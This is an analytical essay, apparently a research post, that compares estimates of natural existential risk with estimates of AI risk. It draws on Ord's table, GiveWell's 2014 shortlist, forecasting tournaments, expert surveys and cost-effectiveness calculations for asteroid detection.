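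Later that year someone asked in an online discussion whether scanning for asteroids was a good way to help future generations. Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the problem was "mostly solved". Because all the dinosaur-killers were tracked and over 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids had been found, he saw little room for more funding and thought there were very probably better ways to reduce existential risk. The critic who argued that finding no threat barely lowers the risk was answering this remark, and quoted GiveWell's review, which Shulman had evidently linked to. The survey results clearly influenced Shulman's advice against working on asteroids, but he wasn't recommending AI instead.

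Carl Shulman told two GiveWell analysts that AI posed a larger existential risk than other global catastrophes did, according to GiveWell's summary notes, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*. He reasoned that most catastrophes, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors who could recover. The effects of a nuclear winter fade with time, whereas a hostile AI would become more capable. This reasoning does not depend on how many asteroids astronomers have found, and it would apply equally well if impacts were ten times as common, because most of those would leave survivors too.

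Shulman also mentioned two weaknesses in the literature. Researchers had estimated the chance of an asteroid impact but rarely the chance that it would cause extinction. People who believe that existential risks are large are also more likely to write about them, so published estimates are probably too high on average.

### How GiveWell chose its shortlist

Low estimates of natural risk had their clearest documented effect on priorities in June 2014, when GiveWell was deciding which catastrophic risks to fund work on. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) gave two main considerations, one of which was that natural risks seemed less harmful than human-made ones. It supported this with a general argument and specific estimates.

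The general argument was that humans probably would not have survived this long if natural extinction risk were high. With a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years. For asteroids, GiveWell started from an average of one possible global catastrophe every 700,000 years, or 1 in 7,000 a century. Since astronomers had found 93 per cent of the asteroids large enough to cause one, the risk for the next century was about 1 in 100,000. Comets might add a similar amount.

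Volcanic eruptions looked worse than asteroids. GiveWell thought there was up to a 1 per cent chance per century of an eruption large enough to cause major crop failures. But nobody could prevent eruptions and few could be predicted, so it was hard to see what a donor could do. Donors could do more about asteroids, but NASA and the B612 Foundation were already working on them.

The shortlist had three entries, in the order in which Alexander Berger, who wrote the post, would have chosen them:

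1. Biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics as well as biological weapons and accidents.
2. Research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.
3. Potential risks from AI.

GiveWell guessed that each might have at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, a thousand times its figure for asteroids. Yet the first choice was partly a natural hazard, because GiveWell believed that natural pandemics, especially flu, were probably the greatest current biological threat, though engineered ones might overtake them later.

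AI came last on the shortlist because GiveWell had not finished investigating it and its staff disagreed. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, added a note that he found the cause considerably more promising, because the stakes were high enough to justify the work even if it had little chance of making a difference. Low natural risk helped keep asteroids and eruptions off the shortlist, but neither Berger nor Karnofsky cited it in their disagreement about where AI belonged.

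### Ord's table

In 2020 Toby Ord put a number on every major risk. The table in *The Precipice* gives his estimates of the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Risk | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
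| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

By these estimates, unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, is a thousand times as dangerous as all natural risks combined. Impacts make up only about 1 per cent of the natural risk, and eruptions make up nearly all the rest.

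These are chances of permanent disaster, so Ord had to judge how bad each hazard would be as well as how often it occurs. A review of the book on the blog Slate Star Codex gives the rate of large supervolcanic eruptions as one every 80,000 years, or 1 in 800 a century. At that rate, Ord's 1 in 10,000 implies that about 8 per cent of them would be existential catastrophes. Aird's database also includes a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which puts the chance of an irreversible collapse or extinction at about 1 in 770,000 for a major asteroid impact and 1 in 3.3 million for a supervolcano. Their asteroid figure is close to Ord's, but their supervolcano figure is about 300 times lower than his.

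Ord lists naturally arising pandemics with the anthropogenic risks because modern conditions have probably made them worse. Counting them as natural would double his total for natural risk to 1 in 5,000, and his estimate for AI would still be 500 times as high.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord used the survival record to explain why he rated engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. He said total natural risk could not be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 a century. He accepted that this limit did not quite apply to modern pandemics, but thought medicine and humanity's spread across the world might make up for the added danger. He pointed out that evolution does not favour a virus for killing its hosts, whereas a person could design one to kill as many people as possible.

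Ord reached the figure for AI differently. He told 80,000 Hours that there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80 per cent chance that they would stay in control of their future if they did. Multiplying 50 per cent by the 20 per cent chance of losing control gives 1 in 10. The 50 per cent roughly follows the views of AI experts and the 80 per cent is Ord's own judgement, and neither is based on information about natural hazards.

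Ord described all the figures in the table as personal estimates that a reader of the evidence need not share, and the caption says each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) judged that this range understated the uncertainty. The total assumes that people will act to reduce the risks. If they mostly kept ignoring them, Ord would put the total at 1 in 3.

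In his essay, Aird wrote that he felt natural pandemics must be more dangerous than Ord's figure implied, but that he mostly dismissed the feeling because of the argument from survival. He kept a little doubt because pandemics have changed and because the argument applies better to extinction than to collapse. By then 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, recommended work on seven problems. The list began with AI, followed by biological risks, nuclear security and climate change, and did not include asteroids or eruptions.

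### The argument step by step

Ord's argument has four steps, and Bostrom had made roughly the first three in 2013:

1. The chance that nature will end humanity this century is small, and there is evidence for an upper limit on it.
2. Humans have no long record of surviving new technologies, so that limit does not apply to them.
3. Some new technologies could be far more likely than nature to cause an existential catastrophe.
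4. AI is the most dangerous of these technologies.

People who accept all four still need to show that work on AI would do some good before they put it first. Aird made this point about Ord's table, which covers only the size of each risk, not how easily people could reduce it or how many are already trying.

The asteroid surveys and the fossil record, which covers all natural causes of extinction, both support the first step in the case, that natural risk is low. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes Ord making only a modest version of this claim, that natural risk could not really be as high as 1 per cent a century.

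The second step depends mostly on how long each technology has existed. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the formula that gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction, surviving that long rules out only risks above about 1 in 35 a year. There is no record at all for an AI that can outperform people at everything. A missing record means the danger could be high, but by itself it gives no more reason to call a new technology deadly than to call it safe.

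The third and fourth steps therefore need evidence about the technologies themselves, which fossils and telescopes cannot provide. For engineered pandemics, Ord pointed to weapons programmes and laboratory accidents. For AI, he relied on expert forecasts and the argument that humans control the Earth's future because of their intelligence and could lose that control to something more intelligent.

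On Ord's figures, the ranking of AI above natural risks depends little on the surveys. If astronomers had never looked for asteroids, and his estimate of impact risk were twenty times higher as a result, it would be 1 in 50,000 a century. Total natural risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,300, and AI would still be more than 800 times as dangerous as all natural risks combined. The surveys did change the case for spending more on asteroids, as GiveWell's shortlist and Shulman's advice both show.

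The survival record matters more to the argument because it is the only evidence that covers natural hazards nobody has discovered. Without it, Ord could have added up the known hazards but would have had to guess at the rest, as he did for unforeseen anthropogenic risks, which he put at 1 in 30.

The agreement between these documents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom ran the institute where Shulman was a research associate, and GiveWell consulted Shulman before drawing up its shortlist. Ord, who also worked at Oxford, was a trustee of 80,000 Hours. GiveWell said in 2014 that most people who compared catastrophic risks had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that GiveWell also had strong ties to it. Aird warned that the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates.

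### Asteroids as a success story

After these researchers stopped recommending asteroid detection as a cause, they still used it as their best example of people noticing a threat to civilisation and reducing it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters. Within four decades, astronomers had won support from both parties in Congress and begun the search. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, suggested that the work went so quickly because it was cheap enough for one country to do alone.

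Bostrom had also argued in 2013 that any country with a space industry could build an asteroid defence that protected everyone, but that preventing an arms race or halting a dangerous line of research might require every country to take part. Shulman told GiveWell that lobbying for asteroid research had been "highly successful" because governments only had to spend more on methods that already worked. Nuclear policy was harder, since governments already spent billions on it and a bad policy could make war more likely.

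Shulman believed that a bad asteroid policy could not increase the risk. That is true of searching for asteroids, but not necessarily of deflecting them, since Sagan and Ostro had feared that someone might use deflection as a weapon. According to Slate Star Codex, Ord was unsure whether anyone should study deflection because of the same worry.

No one has worked out how to stop the largest asteroids. In 2002 Bostrom thought a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting a threatening body if astronomers saw it in time. While writing his book, Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed methods would work on the asteroids most likely to cause extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre wide, so it is about a thousand times as hard to push. He suggested that astronomers might now do more good by studying comets,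 which the surveys have covered much less.

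## Does low natural risk show that AI is the largest risk?

Ord's estimate for AI is a thousand times his estimate for all natural risks combined, so either number could be badly wrong and AI would still rank higher. Long records limit how wrong the natural estimate can be, but the estimate for AI is based on arguments and expert opinion.

### The ranking without the surveys

Without the asteroid surveys, Ord's estimate of impact risk would be about twenty times higher. That factor slightly overstates the effect of the surveys, because his estimate also covers comets. The table shows the total natural risk under several assumptions, alongside his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI.

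| Assumption | Impacts | Eruptions | Natural total | AI is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's own figures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 990 times |
| No surveys | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 830 times |
| Much safer eruptions | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 770,000 | 77,000 times |
| Much safer eruptions, no surveys | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 49,000 | 4,900 times |
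| No surveys, every large impact is an existential catastrophe | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 375 times |
| The same, and so is every super-eruption | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 165 | 17 times |

Eruptions make up nearly all of Ord's total for natural risk, so without the asteroid surveys, it would be only about a fifth higher. The surveys matter more if eruptions are less dangerous than he thinks. With Pamlin and Armstrong's figure of 1 in 3.3 million for a supervolcano, finding the asteroids cut the natural total about sixteenfold. But the risk from AI would still be almost 5,000 times the natural total from before the search.

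The estimate in the last row is far too high for extinction, since humans have probably survived about a dozen super-eruptions. It is harder to rule out as the risk of a modern economy collapsing permanently. Even if it were right, a 1 in 10 risk from AI would be 17 times the natural risk. Anyone who doubts that AI is the larger risk therefore has to doubt the estimate for AI.

### How low the AI estimate would have to be

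Low natural risk does not make AI more dangerous. It means that human activity accounts for a larger share of the total risk, but it does not increase the total. For example, if the risk were 1 in 10,000 from nature and 1 in 1,000 from human activity, human activity would account for 91 per cent of the total, but the total would be only about 1 in 900.

For natural risk to overtake AI, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century would have to be below the figure in the second column:

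| Natural risk per century | AI estimate that equals it | Ord's AI figure would be too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's total, 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 times |
| The same plus natural pandemics, 1 in 5,000 | 0.02% | 500 times |
| Ord's best guess from the survival record, 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Bound from 200,000 years of survival, 1 in 870 | 0.11% | 87 times |
| Stricter bound from the same record, 1 in 140 | 0.7% | 14 times |

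The last two rows are upper limits on natural extinction risk. Even if natural risk were at those limits, Ord's estimate of AI risk would have to be at least 14 times too high for the two risks to be equal.

AI's lead over other human-made dangers is much smaller. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so it would exceed the risk from AI if his AI estimate were just over three times too high. He allows for about that much error in each estimate. Low natural risk doesn't show whether AI or biotechnology is the larger risk.

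### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers.

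Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades. The organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, as well as for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers for 2100:

| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
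| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The AI specialists gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale and a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction. Their extinction estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but both groups ranked AI far above natural hazards. The superforecasters thought AI was about 90 times as likely to cause extinction as all natural causes except disease.

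The ranking changes for disasters that most people survive. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates for the two natural categories of such disasters add up to 1.05 per cent, half the figure for AI. The gap between AI and natural risk is therefore huge only for extinction, and someone mainly concerned with preventing deaths has less reason to treat natural hazards as negligible.

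The comparison also depends on the period. For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.0001 per cent, a quarter of their figure for natural causes. They expected natural risk to build up steadily, but nearly all the risk from AI to come after 2030.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the relative size of the risks but not on their absolute size. They did roughly agree on how nuclear war compares with natural risk, but the superforecasters rated AI only five times as dangerous as nuclear war, while Ord rated it a hundred times as dangerous.

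Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

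In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088 per cent. That is below the 200,000-year survival bound in the table above, but almost nine times Ord's natural total. The superforecasters may have scored well partly because they were a small group whose members knew one another's opinions.

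### Newer estimates

The highest recent figures come from people who work on the problem. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked people attending a meeting on existential risk in February 2026 to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median of 59 answers was 25 per cent, and the lowest was 5 per cent. Disempowerment is broader than extinction, and one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 per cent and thought that a future without humans in charge might still be good.

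This group's views are weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because people who think AI is safe rarely make a career of AI safety. The organisers acknowledged this bias. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented only about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

A 2023 survey covered a much wider group: 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median chance they gave of an outcome like human extinction was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on one. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. But people who publish AI research are not necessarily good at forecasting AI's effects on civilisation.

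The table compares these answers with Ord's natural total of 1 in 10,000. It also includes one of the lowest published estimates, Fodor's, which Hadshar lists.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Compared with natural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 2,500 times |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 1,000 times |
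| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | 5% | 500 times |
| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 300 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 38 times |
| Fodor | Extinction by 2120 | 0.0005% | a twentieth |

The rows cover different outcomes and dates, so small differences between them mean little. Only Fodor's estimate of AI risk is lower than natural risk. The AI safety leaders' median is 50,000 times higher than his estimate, and individual answers vary even more. A commenter on the 2026 survey calculated that the middle 90 per cent of tournament participants' answers ranged from about 1 in a million to 37 per cent, excluding seven answers of zero. Some participants therefore thought AI was less dangerous than nature, though the median AI risk for both groups was well above natural risk.

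The latest large set of forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers catastrophe rather than extinction. In May and June, a panel answered questions about an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The questions described two scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

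The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 15 per cent. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid case, but only about 30 per cent in the slow one. Whether AI accounts for most of the risk therefore depends on how fast it develops, and evidence about natural hazards cannot help predict that.

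### What the superforecasters got wrong

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI progress that occurred on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while the specialists had given it 24.6 per cent. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

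Later forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the benchmarks it examined, though they underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

The superforecasters may not have underestimated AI's danger just because they underestimated its abilities. Someone can expect very capable AI and also expect people to control it. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about long-term risk. Superforecasters and specialists also scored nearly the same once the scores included questions on other subjects, such as clean energy.

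But the superforecasters' answers to a follow-up survey suggest that faster progress should raise their estimate. When they assumed that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3 per cent. The specialists' median for 2100 rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Anyone who trusts the superforecasters' judgement about danger but now expects AI sooner than they did should therefore use a figure nearer 1 per cent, which is a hundred times Ord's total for natural risk.

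### Can a measured rate be compared with a judgement?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction by AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. It gives alien invasion as an example of a danger that governments sensibly ignore. Anyone could assign a probability to that too, but listing the number beside an asteroid count would not make it evidence.

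Deaths caused by AI so far are not enough to estimate the extinction risk from AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend. A trend would also describe existing systems, while the worry is about future ones.

When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in a million, the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. That difference is far larger than the thousandfold gap in Ord's table. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute expected the wording to affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody in the discussion knew how much less.

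Ord's estimate of natural risk also relies partly on judgement. Geologists can estimate how often super-eruptions happen, but Ord had to judge what share of them would destroy civilisation for good. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers the data on natural threats more robust, but warns that even for natural extinction there is little evidence because the events are so rare. Still, the survival record puts an upper limit on natural extinction risk but not on the AI estimate.

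Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI could be thousands of times too high, but it can be at most ten times too low, since no probability exceeds 100 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also says it is unclear whether the estimate covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that make disastrous mistakes, obey a malicious owner or upset the balance between nuclear powers.

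Ranking the risks creates another bias. The top entry in a list of uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be too high, because a large overestimate is one way to reach the top. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose two hazards each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. Researchers can measure the first exactly, but their estimate for the second is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The second will rank first half the time, but only when they have overestimated it at 1 in 100. AI is the most uncertain large entry in Ord's table, so some correction is reasonable, but the estimate would have to fall a thousandfold to match the one for natural risk.

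Someone who doubts that AI poses an existential risk can still rate it above all natural risks combined. Suppose a sceptic is 90 per cent sure that AI poses no existential risk and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 1 in 100. The average is 1 in 1,000, ten times Ord's natural total of 1 in 10,000. To bring the average down to that total, the sceptic would have to be 99 per cent sure that there is no risk. This calculation still requires some reason to take the figure of 1 in 100 seriously. People who think the arguments about AI are no better than those about alien invaders will reject that figure, so the disagreement still depends on how strong the arguments about AI are.

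### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk, which people usually cite as a reason to spend more on reducing it, tend to weaken the case for that spending.

The simplest version of the model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If people survive this century, the expected value of the future is v/r. At a risk of 1 in 6, for example, they will see about six more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

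f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of the danger this century is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the danger is 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000, because a higher risk makes prevention more likely to save the future but also makes that future shorter on average. Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, gives another version in which each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount. The gain is then f × v/r, where f is the fraction of this century's risk removed, v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. If the risk is a hundred times higher, the same proportional cut is worth a hundredth as much.

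People who think the risk is high can reply that the danger is temporary, a "time of perils" in the words of Thorstad's title. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, humanity will last an average of 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Cutting the present risk by a fraction f is then worth about 1,700 × f × v.

Low natural risk matters a great deal to this reply because natural hazards would limit how long the future can be even if people eliminated every danger they had created. At a natural risk of 1 in 100 a century, the future would last about 100 centuries on average, and preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth a hundredth as much. The fossil evidence therefore supports the value of preventing such a catastrophe more directly than the claim that one is likely. But it does not show that the human-made risk will ever fall to the natural level.

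Thorstad doubts that high estimates of existential risk can justify giving it overwhelming priority. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought the paper's model assumed too much about how hard the risk is to reduce. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, which counts as low in the model, would make it practically impossible for humanity to last 10 billion years. The commenter found that absurd and noted that people routinely make failures less likely.

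None of this changes which risk is largest. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Thorstad has separately criticised Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. If that criticism is right, the gap between AI and the next-largest risk is wider than in Ord's table.

### What the next dollar buys

The largest risk is not always the best one to spend more on. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median risk of 25 per cent, but on average they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on the risk of AI systems seizing power. They wanted much more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research as one of the fields most in need of significantly more resources.

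When the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. After the tournament, superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion, assuming nobody was already spending anything on these risks, and gave nuclear risk the most. They may have favored AI for the extra $10,000 because they thought it was more underfunded than nuclear risk.

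In 2007 Jason Matheny estimated that a hypothetical system to find every near-Earth asteroid over the next century and deflect any that threatened to hit would cost about $2.50 for each year of life saved. The figure was that low because he counted the future generations who would never live if an impact caused extinction, and gave their lives no less weight for being far in the future.

Newberry updated this work in 2021 by looking at searches that had already taken place and treating deflection as a separate matter. The formula is

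cost per life = cost of search / (chance of impact × deaths × chance that a warning averts them)

The deaths are a quarter of an average population of 7.5 billion. With the chances of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20 given earlier, the $600 million search would be expected to save 19,000 lives, at $31,600 each. US government programmes typically value a life at around $9 million, so the search was cheap by that standard. But Newberry also estimates that the most effective charities can save a life for about $3,500, about a ninth of the search's cost per life.

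The cost per life saved depends heavily on the assumptions. If a warning had a 50% chance of averting the disaster, the cost would fall to about $3,200. If an impact killed a tenth of humanity, as the National Research Council assumed, it would rise to $80,000.

The $600 million may also be the wrong cost to use. Newberry cites an estimate of about $70 million for the programme up to 2013, but warns that it may be incomplete. By then astronomers had found more than 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids, the only ones the calculation covers. At $70 million, the search cost about $3,700 per expected life saved, close to the figure for the best charities.

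Newberry also counted future generations. If an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and humanity would otherwise have 100 trillion lives ahead of it on Earth, the search cost about $18,000 per life saved. If people could spread through the solar system, one dollar would save about 500 million future lives. The second figure depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future lives, and that assumption would make nearly any reduction in extinction risk look worthwhile.

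Further searching looks much less cost-effective. Newberry estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids might cost $1.2 billion and would address a 1 in 120,000 chance of losing 1.9 billion lives. That is about 16,000 expected deaths, or $75,000 per life. Unlike the earlier calculation, however, this one leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would help. Including that chance, the search would save about 800 lives in expectation, at $1.5 million each.

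The estimate for extinction has the same problem. Newberry estimates that saving a life would cost just under $1,800, but this assumes that every asteroid wider than 10 kilometres would cause extinction and that every warning would prevent it. Using the earlier assumptions for both multiplies the cost by 2,000, to $3.6 million. More searching could still pass a government's test at either of the corrected costs, but a donor could save hundreds of times as many lives by giving to the best charities. Searching for comets would probably be worse value, because they are harder to track and, on Newberry's figures, pose about the same remaining risk.

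Donors could instead lobby for a deflection rocket to be kept ready. Whether this is good value depends largely on whether taxpayers' money is counted as well as donors'. Suppose $20 million of lobbying has an even chance of persuading Congress to spend $2 billion. The plan costs $20 million if only the donors' money counts, but about $1 billion on average if taxpayers' money counts equally. Counting only the donors' money makes the plan look about fifty times better, so an estimate that lobbying beats the best charities may depend more on this accounting choice than on the risk from asteroids.

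Work on AI would have to reduce risk only slightly to do as much good as more asteroid searching. Suppose 10 per cent of impacts by the remaining large asteroids would be existential catastrophes. If the $1.2 billion search found all these asteroids and a warning had a 1 in 20 chance of averting disaster, the search would lower existential risk by 1 in 24 million. On Ord's estimate of AI risk, spending the same money on AI would do as much good if it reduced that risk by one part in 2.4 million. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, it would have to reduce the risk by about one part in 90,000.

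Those are tiny fractions, but astronomers can count the asteroids they find, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much a safety project reduces the risk from AI. Some projects may even increase it. One respondent to the 2026 survey thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the companies building AI, and considered this fine but not enough. But if the people they train mainly speed up AI development, funding the fellowships could do harm, however large the risk is.
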